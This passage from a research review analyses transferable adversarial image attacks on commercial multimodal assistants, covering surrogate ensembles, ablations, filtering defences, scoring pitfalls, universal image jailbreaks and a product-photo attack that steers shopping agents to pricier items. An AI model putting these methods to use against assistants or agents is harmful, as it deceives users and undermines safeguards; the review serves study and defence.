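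| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| Average | 41.7% | 45.2% | 66.7% |

With 1,000 pairs, each figure has a standard error of at most 1.6 points, so IAU-FOA's lead is clear on every model. Coincidental matches must be rare, because the weakest attack in the earlier comparison succeeded on only 0.1% of pairs. On the six earlier assistants, the source and target were about as similar to begin with when the attack succeeded as when it failed, with average CLIP similarities of 0.475 and 0.466.

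The August results are also a fairer test than the 75.0% figure. Jia and colleagues chose the number of clusters and two other settings by comparing success rates on the six earlier assistants, so those models were not fully held out. They did not use the five August models to choose these settings.

### Weighing the ingredients

To find out what each part of IAU-FOA contributes, Jia and colleagues removed the parts one at a time and attacked the six earlier assistants with 100 pairs.

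| Version | Average success | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 85.5% | |
| Without photometric copies | 67.5% | 18.0 points |
| Without patch alignment | 69.2% | 16.3 points |
| With equal encoder weights | 80.0% | 5.5 points |
| With balanced transport | 81.2% | 4.3 points |

Removing the photometric copies reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-5.4 from 81% to 50%, and removing the patch alignment instead reduced it to 55%.

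Much of the benefit seems to come from averaging several varied copies rather than from changing brightness and colour in particular. Admix, an older method that makes five copies by mixing in other pictures, reached 81.8%, recovering 14.3 of the 18.0 points. This also helps explain why random colour changes failed in M-Attack, where they replaced the crops. In IAU-FOA, they are added to a separate spatial preparation of the views, a step that Jia and colleagues leave out of their formulas.

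The two smaller effects are less certain. Using eight clusters instead of ten lowered success from 85.5% to 79.3%, a bigger loss than equal weighting caused, yet six clusters gave 82.2%. Running 400 steps instead of 300 lowered success by 3 points, and 500 steps raised it again by 2. Such irregular changes suggest that differences of a few points are partly noise. Random encoder weights did slightly better than equal ones, at 81.7%, so some of the benefit of adaptive weighting may come simply from varying the weights.

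The full method scored 85.5% on these 100 pairs but 75.0% on the 1,000. The 100 pairs were easier by about 10 points for all three attacks. MPCAttack scored 69.0% on the 100 pairs and 58.9% on the 1,000, and M-Attack-V2 scored 63.8% and 53.7%. Because the rival attacks show the same gap, tuning the full method's settings on a small sample can't be the main reason for it. The ablation can still show which components matter, but its absolute success rates are too high.

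It also leaves part of the improvement over FOA-Attack unexplained. The main additions were the photometric copies and the relaxed transport. The drops from removing each one separately add up to 22.3 points, but the gap between the two attacks on 1,000 pairs was 35.3 points. The additions may reinforce each other, or the new settings for older parts of the method may have helped.

The ablation's main limitation is that it never varies the number of encoders; even the equal-weighting version uses all five. Without photometric copies, five encoders with one copy per step reach 67.5%, but there is no matching test of one encoder with five copies. The results therefore show that more views help an attack that already uses several encoders, but not how well many views would work with a single encoder. M-Attack's drops in performance when it removed a single CLIP model suggest that the answer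 depends on which assistant is attacked.

### Filtering the image first

A simple defence is to process every image before the assistant receives it, to try to destroy the perturbation. Jia and colleagues tested six processing methods on the 100 pairs and averaged the results over the six earlier assistants.

| Treatment | What it does | IAU-FOA | M-Attack-V2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 85.5% | 63.8% |
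| JPEG compression | Discards fine detail, at quality 75 | 80.3% | 55.7% |
| Bit-depth reduction | Rounds each colour value to one of 16 levels | 77.8% | 50.8% |
| Total-variation minimisation | Smooths the image but keeps strong edges | 73.7% | 49.5% |
| ComDefend | Compresses and rebuilds the image with a trained network | 61.8% | 37.0% |
| Median filtering | Replaces each pixel with the median of a 3 by 3 block | 60.5% | 34.3% |
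| DISCO | Purifies the image with a trained network | 58.7% | 29.7% |

Each treatment stopped IAU-FOA on fewer than half of the images. Mild processing, such as rounding to 16 levels, achieves little. The levels are 17 steps apart, so a change of 16 steps still moves a colour value to a different level 94% of the time. Median filtering does more because it removes isolated spikes. IAU-FOA also kept a larger share of its successes than M-Attack-V2 did. Under DISCO, it kept 69%, compared with 47% for M-Attack-V2.

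Heavier purification can do much better. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* tests DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image generator. A light version reduced M-Attack-V2's success from 99% to 72% on GPT-4o and from 67% to 20% on Claude 3.7. With three times as many denoising steps, success fell to 7% on GPT-4o and 6% on Claude 3.7. At that strength, the process comes close to generating a new picture. Neither set of defence results shows how well the assistants still describe ordinary photographs after such treatment, which a defender would also need to know.

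The researchers applied all these filters themselves, so the results don't measure how well the vendors' own defences work. Any processing the vendors already do was also active in the tests on unfiltered images. The attackers also built their images without allowing for the filters. Someone who expected median filtering could add filtered copies to the crops and brightness changes in the search, so the measured protection is probably an upper limit for these filters.

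## Adding different surrogate models, and how success is scored

M-Attack-V2 and IAU-FOA use four or five encoders and get much of their variety from extra views of the image. Other attackers have focused on adding models. An early test on a commercial assistant, the 2023 study of Google's Bard, used a multi-model ensemble with CLIP models at a budget of 16/255. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024; a different team from the one that introduced ensemble attacks in 2016) scaled up to 64 classifiers or 12 CLIP models. They report a success rate 40% higher than earlier attacks on commercial assistants and cite the Bard study for comparison. But they didn't test Bard, so the 40% doesn't isolate the effect of adding models.

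### Success rises with the logarithm of the number of models

The 64 classifiers ranged from AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, to recent vision transformers. Liu and colleagues drew groups of 1 to 64 at random and used each group to build targeted adversarial examples from 100 photographs. The target labels were cat, car, ship, deer and bird. Each attack ran for 40 steps with a perturbation budget of 8/255, half the usual budget for transfer studies. They then tested the examples on seven held-out classifiers.

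With $T$ for the number of surrogates, they fitted

$$\text{attack success rate} = \alpha \log T + C .$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $C$ depend on the target model and the label. Because success rises linearly with the logarithm of the ensemble size, each doubling adds the same number of percentage points, and each extra model adds less than the one before. Liu and colleagues report an improvement of more than 30% on classifiers. If that means 30 points over the whole range from 1 to 64 models, each doubling adds about 5 points. The 64th model then adds about 0.1 points, and the next 5 points would require 64 more models.

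The line fits only roughly. The mean squared error of the fitted success rates, on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.0023 and 0.0040 for the five labels. That means the line typically misses by 5 or 6 percentage points, about as much as doubling the number of models adds. Sampling noise could explain much of the miss, because a success rate measured on 100 images has a standard error of up to 5 points. The data therefore show that success keeps rising up to 64 models, but not whether it follows a straight line or a gentle curve.

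The line must also flatten eventually, since no attack can succeed on more than 100% of images. In their untargeted tests, Liu and colleagues had to cut the budget to 2/255 to keep the success rate from reaching 100%.

Part of the rise may occur because larger groups are more likely to include a model that resembles the target. If 5 of the 64 classifiers closely resembled the target, a randomly chosen group would include at least one of them 8% of the time with 1 model, 28% with 4, and 78% with 16. Success would then rise with group size even if the other 59 models contributed nothing. Liu and colleagues note that results for small groups varied a lot with the choice of models, as this explanation predicts. An attacker who knew which models resembled the target could skip most of the others.

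Choosing surrogates well also saves computation. *X-Transfer Attacks* describes a universal perturbation that fools many CLIP encoders and the systems built on them. The attacker finds it by selecting only a small, suitable subset of a large pool of surrogates as the attack proceeds. The selective ensemble attack of Yang and colleagues instead picked its four models at random in every step.

### The theorem doesn't explain the line

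Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem about large ensembles. Let $L(x)$ be the average loss for the target label over all classifiers, $x^{*}$ the image that minimises it within the budget, and $\hat{x}$ the image that minimises the average over $T$ surrogates. If the surrogates are independent draws from the population and $\hat{x}$ approaches $x^{*}$ as $T$ grows, the distance between the two images shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ and the difference in loss in proportion to $1/T$. For cross-entropy loss, they give the size of that difference as roughly

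$$L(\hat{x}) - L(x^{*}) \approx \frac{D}{2T},$$

where $D$ is the number of pixel values.

This formula is not useful for forecasting at the sizes tested. A 224 by 224 image has 150,528 pixel values, so with 64 surrogates the formula gives a difference of about 1,176, while the measured losses were usually between 0 and 10. Getting the formula's value below 10 would take more than 7,500 surrogates.

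The cross-entropy version also depends on a doubtful step. It takes the covariance of the models' gradients to be equal to the average Hessian of the loss. If one model gives the target label probability $p$, and $g$ is the gradient of its loss $-\log p$, then its Hessian is

$$g g^{\top} - \frac{\nabla^2 p}{p} .$$

The two quantities are equal only if the last term averages to zero over all the models, and nothing guarantees that. In ordinary statistics, a similar identity holds because the probabilities of all possible observations add up to 1. Here, classifiers take the place of observations, and the probabilities they give to one label don't have to add up to any fixed number.

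Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers aren't independent draws, because all were trained on ImageNet. They treat the theorem as a sign that the attack converges, and only the experiments support the logarithmic law.

### When the surrogates' gradients conflict

Adding models helped some search methods more than others. Liu and colleagues ran Dong and colleagues' momentum attack for ten steps with 1 to 30 surrogates and found that the combined gradient shrank towards zero as they added models. They suspect that ordinary classifiers' gradients point in nearly random directions and so cancel when averaged, a problem they call gradient conflict.

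Some shrinkage of the averaged gradient is harmless. Averaging is meant to cancel the parts that the models don't share, and thirty unrelated gradients of length 1 have an average of length about $1/\sqrt{30}$, or 0.18. The momentum attack also rescales each gradient and then moves every pixel value by a fixed amount, so a small gradient doesn't shorten its steps. Cancellation does harm if the search reaches an image where the models' gradients point in opposite directions and no small change improves the average objective, although a better image exists elsewhere within the perturbation budget.

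The common-weakness attack of Chen, Zhang and colleagues avoided the shrinkage by making the surrogates' gradients more alike. Liu and colleagues found the straight-line rise only with that attack and others that reduce disagreement between gradients. The momentum attack's success also rose with more models, but by less, so disagreement reduced the benefit of a larger ensemble without removing it.

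The study also tested the common-weakness attack with an added image transformation. At each step, this version computes gradients on a copy of the image with an altered frequency spectrum, which makes it a self-ensemble in the wide sense. On three held-out classifiers and two target labels, the transformation raised the success rate by between 6 and 26 points, with an average of 14. At 5 points per doubling of the ensemble, the average gain equals almost three doublings. All the main experiments used this combined attack, so even the largest multi-model ensemble in the study relied on variants of each model.

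### Twelve CLIP models against commercial assistants

Liu and colleagues first gave the images built on classifiers to three open assistants, LLaVA-v1.5, DeepSeek-VL and Phi-3-vision. Success again rose with the number of surrogates, but it started low and rose at a different rate for each assistant. The assistants resisted the attacks better than the held-out classifiers did, which Liu and colleagues take as support for the view that training on both images and text makes a model more robust. But the surrogates and the held-out classifiers had all learned ImageNet's labels, while the assistants had learned from other data and had to name the target in free text. Either difference could also have lowered the success rate.

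For the commercial assistants they switched to 12 publicly available CLIP models and a target photograph. They scored the results in two ways:

- **The stricter rule** requires the assistant's description to state the target object. GPT-4 also judges how distorted the image is, and a badly distorted image counts as a failure.
- **The looser rule** requires only that the description mention the target.

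Under the stricter rule, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded on more than 30% of images for most targets. The paper's headline success rate of over 90% on GPT-4o uses the looser rule and a budget of 16/255. The averages below also use the looser rule.

| Assistant | Five labels, 8/255 | Five labels, 16/255 | Without "car", 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-VL Plus | 57.8% | 86.4% | 94.5% |
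| GPT-4 Turbo | 49.8% | 85.8% | 93.5% |
| GPT-4o | 46.6% | 85.6% | 94.0% |
| Hunyuan-Vision | 46.8% | 84.2% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31.6% | 77.8% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.0% | 73.2% | 81.0% |

The paper claims success rates over 90% on GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo and over 80% on the other commercial assistants. These claims match the averages only if the label "car" is left out. Across all five labels, GPT-4o averages 86%, and Claude and Gemini both average below 80%.

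"Car" was by far the hardest target everywhere. GPT-4o mentioned a cat in 99% of the images aimed at "cat" but a car in only 52% of those aimed at "car". Rarity in training data can't explain this, because photographs of cars are very common and the attack on GPT-4o reached 89% for deer. Liu and colleagues suggested that explanation for why targets such as deer are harder in the tests with classifiers as surrogates. Because success varies so much between targets, an average over five labels depends heavily on which five the researchers chose.

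The results table has no figures for unattacked photographs. This probably matters little for "ship", but about 6% of ImageNet's classes are birds, and the test photographs come from a collection designed for ImageNet classifiers. A few of the 100 photographs may therefore have shown a bird before the attack, unless someone removed those photographs.

Liu and colleagues report that the logarithmic rise also holds for CLIP surrogates at 8/255, but over a short range of 1 to 12 models, or about three and a half doublings. They also observed that the perturbations looked more like the target as they added classifiers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had produced similar recognisable shapes by changing the search.

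### Encoders of different kinds

All CLIP models are trained to match images to captions, so twelve of them may share mistakes that come from that training. MPCAttack, published in 2026, mixes surrogates trained in different ways. Like IAU-FOA, it uses three CLIP encoders, the small multimodal model InternVL3-1B, and the image-only model DINOv2. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes MPCAttack's aim as reducing the bias from the surrogates.

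The earlier formula for averaging shows why a mixture of models could beat a larger set of one kind. Suppose, using invented values, that the idiosyncratic errors of any two CLIP models have a correlation of 0.6, and those of every other pair of encoders have a correlation of 0.2.

| Surrogates | Variance left after averaging |
| --- | --- |
| Three CLIP models | $0.73v$ |
| Five CLIP models | $0.68v$ |
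| Twelve CLIP models | $0.63v$ |
| Three CLIP models and two encoders of other kinds | $0.46v$ |

In this example, adding two non-CLIP encoders reduces the error far more than adding nine more CLIP models. The non-CLIP encoders would help less if the commercial assistant's encoder closely resembled CLIP, because much of what the CLIP models share would then be useful against it.

In Jia and colleagues' tests on six commercial assistants, MPCAttack succeeded on 58.9% of pairs and M-Attack on 34.8%. Both attacks used the same five encoders, so the mixture of encoders can't explain the gap. A likelier cause is MPCAttack's search method, which combines the encoders' features and matches them contrastively, pulling the attacked image towards its target and pushing it away from other images.

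### PRAF-Attack: more layers and a target that sharpens

Wang, Ma and colleagues kept MPCAttack's five encoders and added a self-ensemble of layers. Their three-part method, PRAF-Attack, builds on M-Attack's random crops and runs for 300 steps with a perturbation limit of 16/255.

PRAF-Attack searches in three stages, using a sharper target image in each. In the first stage, the attacker shrinks the target to 56 by 56 pixels and enlarges it again, which leaves a blocky picture with little detail. The second stage uses 112 by 112 pixels and the third uses the full 224 by 224. This is meant to settle the broad layout before the search fits details that may matter to only one encoder. PRAF-Attack changes the resolution of the target image, whereas Fort and Lakshminarayanan built the perturbation itself at many resolutions.

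**Layers that agree with the final one.** Most attacks of this type match only the encoder's last layer. PRAF-Attack also matches some intermediate layers, which it chooses by comparing gradients. Let $g$ be the gradient that brings the final outputs of all encoders closer to the target, and $g_n^{(l)}$ the gradient that does the same for the average patch vector at layer $l$ of encoder $n$. Each layer gets the score

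$$S(n,l) = \frac{g \cdot g_n^{(l)}}{\|g\|\,\|g_n^{(l)}\|} .$$

The attack uses the layers ranked first, third and fifth, and skips the second and fourth because neighbouring layers carry similar information. This balances the two strategies in the theory of ensemble attacks, since the layers have to agree with the overall direction but shouldn't duplicate each other.

Wang, Ma and colleagues say they choose the layers afresh at each stage. But as they describe it, the score always uses the unattacked source image and the full-resolution target, neither of which changes between stages. Unless the calculation includes random crops, all three stages should select the same layers.

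Within each chosen layer, the attack compares every patch of the attacked image with the patch at the same position in the target, and keeps only the 60% that are already most similar. An encoder with 16-pixel patches divides the image into 196 patches, so 117 remain. The loss for a layer combines the match of these patches, with a weight of 1.5, and the match of the layer's summary vector, with a weight of 0.5.

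This takes much less computation than the optimal transport in FOA-Attack, but it is less flexible. PRAF-Attack compares only patches in the same position, while optimal transport can match a wheel on the left of one picture with a wheel on the right of another. PRAF-Attack also favours positions that are easy to match, such as those where both pictures show sky, and these may have little effect on the assistant's output.

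Wang, Ma and colleagues tested PRAF-Attack with 1,000 image pairs on six open assistants and six commercial ones, two each from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families. The newest commercial models were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.7. They report that PRAF-Attack consistently transferred better than seven earlier attacks. It is unclear how much of this lead comes from the method, because they describe the other attacks' surrogates ambiguously. They write that the earlier attacks used the default settings from their own papers, but also that all except AdvDiffVLM followed PRAF-Attack's settings. M-Attack uses three CLIP models by default, so if the earlier attacks used their defaults, PRAF-Attack had two more encoders than M-Attack. AdvDiffVLM follows its own procedure and generates its images with a diffusion model, and those images had visible artefacts.

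### Did Claude's resistance last?

M-Attack originally succeeded on 29% of images with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Liu and colleagues reached 73% on the same assistant with their twelve CLIP models. The two studies used different targets and scoring rules, but M-Attack's success rate was still only 31% under its most lenient rule, which required one matching keyword. Claude 3.5's apparent resistance was therefore due at least partly to weaknesses in particular attacks. M-Attack's success on Claude depended almost entirely on one of its three encoders, and a set of twelve is more likely to include some that work against a given model.

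The most resistant assistant also depended on the perturbation budget. Of the six commercial assistants that Liu and colleagues tested, it was Claude 3.5 at 16/255 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 8/255.

Claude's resistance to M-Attack lasted at least one more generation. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* reports that M-Attack succeeded on only 8% of images with Claude 4.0 and 83% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. By September 2026 the resistance had gone, and M-Attack fooled Claude Sonnet 5.5 far more often than GPT-6 Astra. In Jia and colleagues' August tests, M-Attack-V2 also did twice as well against Claude Opus 5 as against GPT-5.6 Sol. Knowing which vendor made a model is therefore a poor guide to how well that vendor's next model will resist.

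### Larger ensembles against defended classifiers

Liu and colleagues also used their 64 classifiers to attack six defended systems. Two were adversarially trained, and each of the other four processes the image first, using JPEG compression, reduced colour depth, a trained noise remover or DiffPure. In every case, success rose with the logarithm of the number of surrogates. Adding models improved the attack by more than 70% against the noise remover, more than 30% against DiffPure and more than 20% against the adversarially trained networks.

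These are improvements over smaller ensembles, so they don't show how often the defences still worked. Liu and colleagues conclude that simply adding surrogates can break the best current defences, including adversarial training, but both of their adversarially trained networks use early methods. One comes from a 2016 study that trained on adversarial examples made mostly in a single step. Results against such networks are weak evidence about the strongest models on RobustBench, which were trained against much stronger attacks.

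The DiffPure result is more striking because the attackers did not account for the purification. DiffPure's noise and image generator should destroy fine patterns specific to one model. If perturbations from larger ensembles look more like the target, the generator is more likely to preserve them as part of the picture.

### When two success rates can be compared

*Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* examined attacks that repeatedly query a cloud service. Researchers had reported success rates of over 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but the attacks were less effective than reported when tested directly on cloud services. The paper attributed the difference to several common mistakes in evaluation.

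An attack on an assistant counts as a success if the assistant's description reaches a chosen similarity score, the pass mark, and this choice can change which attack looks better. Suppose one attack scores 0.4 on every image, while another scores 0.9 on half the images and 0.1 on the rest. With a pass mark of 0.3, the first attack succeeds on 100% of images and the second on 50%. With a pass mark of 0.5, the first succeeds on 0% and the second still succeeds on 50%. Both pass marks are valid, but the lower one measures whether the attack moves the description towards the target at all, while the higher one measures whether the assistant describes something close to the target.

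Changing the scoring rule can also change the ranking of assistants. In M-Attack's original tests, the success rate was 17 points higher against GPT-4o than against Gemini 2.0 Flash when a similarity above 0.3 counted as success. The difference was 1 point when the description had to contain more than half of the target's keywords. The success rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far lower than against the other two under both rules, so its resistance to that attack didn't depend on the scoring.

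Several other conditions need to match before a difference between two studies says anything about the attacks or the assistants.

| Condition | What can happen if it differs |
| --- | --- |
| Perturbation budget | The attack with twelve CLIP models averaged 47% on GPT-4o at 8/255 and 86% at 16/255. |
| Image size | At the same budget, a 448-pixel image gives the attacker four times as many values to change as a 224-pixel one. |
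| Targets | On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same attack reached 91% for "cat" and 42% for "car". |
| Prompt | A yes-or-no question gives the assistant the attacker's answer, and an open question doesn't. |
| Judge | A stricter judge can give the same description a lower score, and judges have changed from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol. |
| Pass mark | M-Attack's tests required a similarity above 0.3, and those of IAU-FOA required at least 0.5. |
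| Unattacked images | Without them, a target that was already in the photograph counts as a success. |
| Model version | M-Attack succeeded on 8% of images with Claude 4.0 and 85% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. |

Two attacks also need to use the same surrogates if the comparison is meant to show which search method is better. Each attack needs to be tested on enough images, too. With 100 images per attack and success rates near 50%, the difference between two independent results has a standard error of about 7 points, so a 10-point lead could easily be chance. With 1,000 images per attack, the standard error is about 2 points.

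## Transfer to harder goals: answers, jailbreaks and agents

Most of the attacks on commercial assistants only had to bring the assistant's description close to a target picture. Getting one particular wrong answer, or an answer the assistant normally refuses to give, is harder.

### Captions and written text

In *Transferable Visual Adversarial Attacks for Proprietary Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hu, Yu and colleagues tested one attack pipeline on several tasks. They thought existing tests relied too much on classification and short captions, so they added tasks in which models answer open-ended questions about images or recognise text in them.

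| Assistant | Captioning, 8/255 | Text recognition, 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 84.8% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 | 47.1% | 24% |

The attack on text did much worse despite having twice the perturbation budget. At equal budgets the difference would probably be larger, since the same doubling greatly strengthened the attack with twelve CLIP models.

One likely reason is that a caption describes the whole scene, while reading text in an image depends on small details. Changing one digit on a price tag hardly alters what the picture is about, so a surrogate that summarises the picture in a single vector gives the attacker little guidance.

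Captioning results are also a poor guide to how assistants compare on other tasks. GPT-4o was 38 points easier to fool than Claude 3.5 on captions but only 7 points easier on text. Hu and colleagues improved the surrogate models, the loss and the data together, so these figures don't separate the effect of using variants of one model from the effect of adding models.

### One image for many harmful requests

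A universal image jailbreak would be more dangerous than a wrong caption, because an attacker could attach the same image to any harmful request and the model would answer instead of refusing. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, looked for such images and found that they almost never transferred to other models.

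They studied more than 40 open multimodal models, 18 of which they built themselves. Most belonged to Prismatic, a family that combines different image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP, or SigLIP with DINOv2) with different language models, such as Vicuna, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. This let them check whether transfer depended on a shared encoder, a shared language model or the language model's safety training.

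The researchers used an ensemble attack to search for one image that made harmful answers more likely across many requests and all the attacked models at once. They then tested the image on requests they had not used in the search. They set no perturbation budget, so the image could look like anything.

To measure success, they asked Claude 3 Opus to rate each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to someone with harmful aims), then rescaled the ratings to 0%–100%. Nonsense did not count as a success. They had also tried two specialised classifiers, but these often disagreed with the researchers' own judgement. The percentages are average ratings, so a score of 50% doesn't mean half the answers were harmful.

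| Attacked | Tested on | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model, repeated for 30 models | Other models | Little or no transfer |
| Eight models together, in three different groups | Models outside the group | No transfer |
| One model | Three models with the same starting weights and extra training data | Rating rose from about 15% to 40–60% |
| One model after one epoch of training | The same model after three epochs | About 40%, compared with 30% without an attack |
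| A model trained in one stage | Its counterpart trained in two stages | No transfer |
| Eight close relatives of the target | The target | Near the maximum, except for the two-stage model |

The attacks always worked on the models used in the search, where the rating reached about 87.5% in the experiments with closely related models. The failures were therefore failures to transfer, and they don't show that the models resist image jailbreaks in general. Safety training didn't make a model noticeably slower to jailbreak when the attacker had its weights.

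Sharing an image encoder with the target didn't help the jailbreak transfer either, even though it lets an attacker compute exactly which vectors an image will produce. Those vectors still have to pass through a connector, the small trained module between the encoder and the language model. The jailbreak did not transfer between two versions of a model that began with identical weights but differed in their training. Two-stage training trains the connector alone and then together with the language model, while one-stage training trains both together from the start. Schaeffer and colleagues take this result as strong evidence that the connection between the encoder and the language model matters.

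### Why eight surrogates didn't help

Adding surrogates usually helps attacks on classifiers by ruling out perturbations that exploit one model's quirks. But the groups of eight multimodal models seem to have ruled out very few perturbations, since jailbreaking all eight took about as many steps as jailbreaking one and reached the same loss.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. A well-known text jailbreak had at most about $10^{100}$ possible strings, while their attack had roughly $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ possible images. With so many options, a search can find an image that jailbreaks eight models but not a ninth.

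The number of possible images can't be the whole explanation, however. At a budget of 16/255, each of the 150,528 values in a standard CLIP input can take up to 33 levels, which allows about $10^{229{,}000}$ images, vastly more than the number of text strings. Yet perturbations within this budget do change what commercial assistants describe, so the goal of the search must matter too.

The exceptions fit the earlier theory of ensemble attacks better. Several of the closely related models were checkpoints of one training run, and the others shared the same starting weights, so attacking them together comes close to a self-ensemble attack. Success rose as the attacker used one, two and then eight of these models, but only for targets from nearly the same population. The researchers have no mathematical definition of "highly similar". An attacker who targets a commercial assistant is also unlikely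 to have eight models closely related to it.

They also tested only open models and lacked the resources to try more sophisticated searches. The method they describe doesn't vary the view of the image during the search, so the results don't show whether a self-ensemble of views would have changed the outcome. They say that their failure doesn't prove such attacks are impossible.

### A geometric explanation

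Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, tried to explain the failures. They cite a second study from 2024, by Rando and colleagues, that independently found the same lack of transfer. In their explanation, they distinguish attacks on a model's input from attacks on its representation, the list of numbers the model computes from the input.

In their simplest case, one network computes $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the representation of input $x$ and $w$ is a list of weights. A second network uses

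$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{\top} w ,$$

where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The two transformations cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input. Any change to the input therefore affects them equally.

Now suppose the attacker adds $\delta$ directly to the representation. The first network's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$. If $Q$ is a random rotation, the attack is as likely to push the second output the wrong way as the right way. For the strongest attack on the first network, the average size of the effect on the second, as a fraction of the effect on the first, is about

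$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}},$$

where $H$ is the number of values in the representation. With 4,096 values, the fraction is only 1.2%. Two networks can thus behave identically on every input and still respond very differently to the same internal change.

Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in ten image classifiers with identical architectures but different random starting points. Image perturbations transferred, but perturbations of the internal layers mostly did not, even when optimised against seven classifiers together. In multimodal models, they found that text jailbreaks could transfer, though a single attack's success on held-out models ranged from 0% to 100%. Image jailbreaks transferred only when the models' representations were very similar after the connector.

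They argue that text is the true input of such a model and that an image acts more like a change to its internal activations. This view fits the jailbreak results but is harder to reconcile with the attacks on image descriptions, which transfer to commercial assistants through images alone.

The two can be reconciled if the encoder processes an adversarial image like any other input. Encoders trained on similar photographs may all represent the same perturbed image as a train, and each language model has learned to describe its own encoder's output. A jailbreak search instead favours any vectors that make the attacked language models comply, and another language model may respond to those vectors quite differently. None of these studies tested this account directly, but it would explain why the target matters more than the number of surrogates.

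### Claims of successful transfer

Niu and colleagues reported transferable image jailbreaks for several open models in 2024. Schaeffer and colleagues examined this claim closely because it contradicted their own results, and much of the disagreement was about scoring.

Niu and colleagues counted an answer as a successful jailbreak unless it began with a listed refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry", so even nonsense would count. Their categories of success also included answers that mostly repeated or rephrased the request.

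Niu and colleagues also didn't report how often the target models answered the same requests without the attack image, so the claim had no baseline. Their success rate for LLaVA was about 25%, roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues saw without any attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave LLaVA the request from a published example of successful transfer but left out the image, it wrote nearly the same answer. Many of the reported differences were around 5 points, while random variation in the models' answers could move a result by 10.

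These objections don't prove that the images had no effect, but they leave little evidence that the images caused the harmful answers.

In the more recent *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) report strong transfer across both models and harmful goals, which would contradict any general claim that universal image jailbreaks can't transfer. They agree that earlier gradient-based methods transfer poorly, and attribute this to overfitting to a single surrogate, but they dispute how far those negative findings extend beyond the older methods. A convincing confirmation would compare each model's answers with and without the image, and would check that the answers are harmful and useful, not just that the model didn't refuse.

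### Are the turtle and portrait a counterexample?

In response to the findings of Schaeffer and colleagues, Fort and Lakshminarayanan call their altered turtle and portrait "a constructive proof to the contrary." The images changed how commercial assistants described them, but each had to change the answer to only one harmless question, whereas a universal jailbreak has to work on many harmful requests.

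An image that makes an assistant misidentify an object doesn't necessarily jailbreak it. An assistant that mistakes a turtle for a cannon has the same safety training as before and can still refuse the same requests. Testing for a jailbreak would require submitting harmful requests with and without the adversarial images and comparing the answers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan report no such test.

The negative study's survey of earlier work lists several image attacks that did transfer when the goal was a misclassification or a chosen output, so both findings can be true.

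The counterexample is stronger evidence against a broader suggestion in the same study, that multimodal models may be more robust than classifiers to gradient-based transfer attacks. Two pictures are little evidence on their own, but later tests on 1,000 image pairs showed that perturbations can change the descriptions many commercial assistants give. The suggestion is better supported for jailbreaks than for image attacks in general.

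### A shopping agent and a second surrogate

If a model can act for its user, an attacker may not need a jailbreak to cause harm. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) studies shopping agents, which read a screenshot of a shop and choose where to tap. In their scenario, a merchant alters a product photo so that an agent asked to buy the cheapest item chooses the merchant's expensive one.

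The test used 200 shopping scenarios in the style of Amazon, eBay and Taobao, each with one cheap item and one expensive item. The attack could change only the expensive item's photo, within a budget of 8/255, and succeeded if the agent selected that item. With full access to the model, it succeeded in 82% of scenarios on one open agent and 79% on another. Without an attack, both agents selected the expensive item only 4% of the time.

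For GPT-4o, which chose the wrong item in only 2% of unattacked scenarios, the result depended heavily on the surrogates:

| Surrogates | Success on GPT-4o |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen-VL | 13% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 16% |
| Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6 | 41% |
| The same two and MiniGPT-4 | 43% |
| The same three and InternVL | 45% |

Adding a second surrogate raises success by much more than a second attempt would explain. Even if the two single-model attacks had worked on entirely different scenarios, trying both would have succeeded at most 29% of the time. Searching against both models together must have found perturbations that neither separate search found. Compared with Qwen-VL alone, the same pair also raised success from 11% to 39% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 9% to 35% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

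The third and fourth surrogates together added only 4 points. With 200 scenarios, each figure near 40% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so this gain could be due to chance. The gains also don't follow the logarithmic law for larger ensembles, under which going from two models to four should add as much as going from one to two. But the shopping test added surrogates in one fixed order, and another order might have spread the gains differently.

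In a separate comparison, adding random resizing to vary the view raised an ordinary momentum attack's success on GPT-4o from 18% to 22%, far less than the 25 points or more gained by adding a second surrogate. In Qian and Kang's own attack, the resizing changes the image by no more than 10% and is applied about half the time, which is much milder than the crops used in M-Attack. The comparison therefore suggests that a second model helps more than weak variation of the view, but it provides little evidence about stronger variation.

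The attack also worked less well on encoders unlike the ones it was built for. It succeeded 82% of the time on a CLIP encoder, 52% on the closely related EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. The success rate was also 82% on the open agent that the researchers attacked with full access. If both 82% figures come from the same test, part of the drop is the usual loss when an attack moves from a known model to a held-out one.

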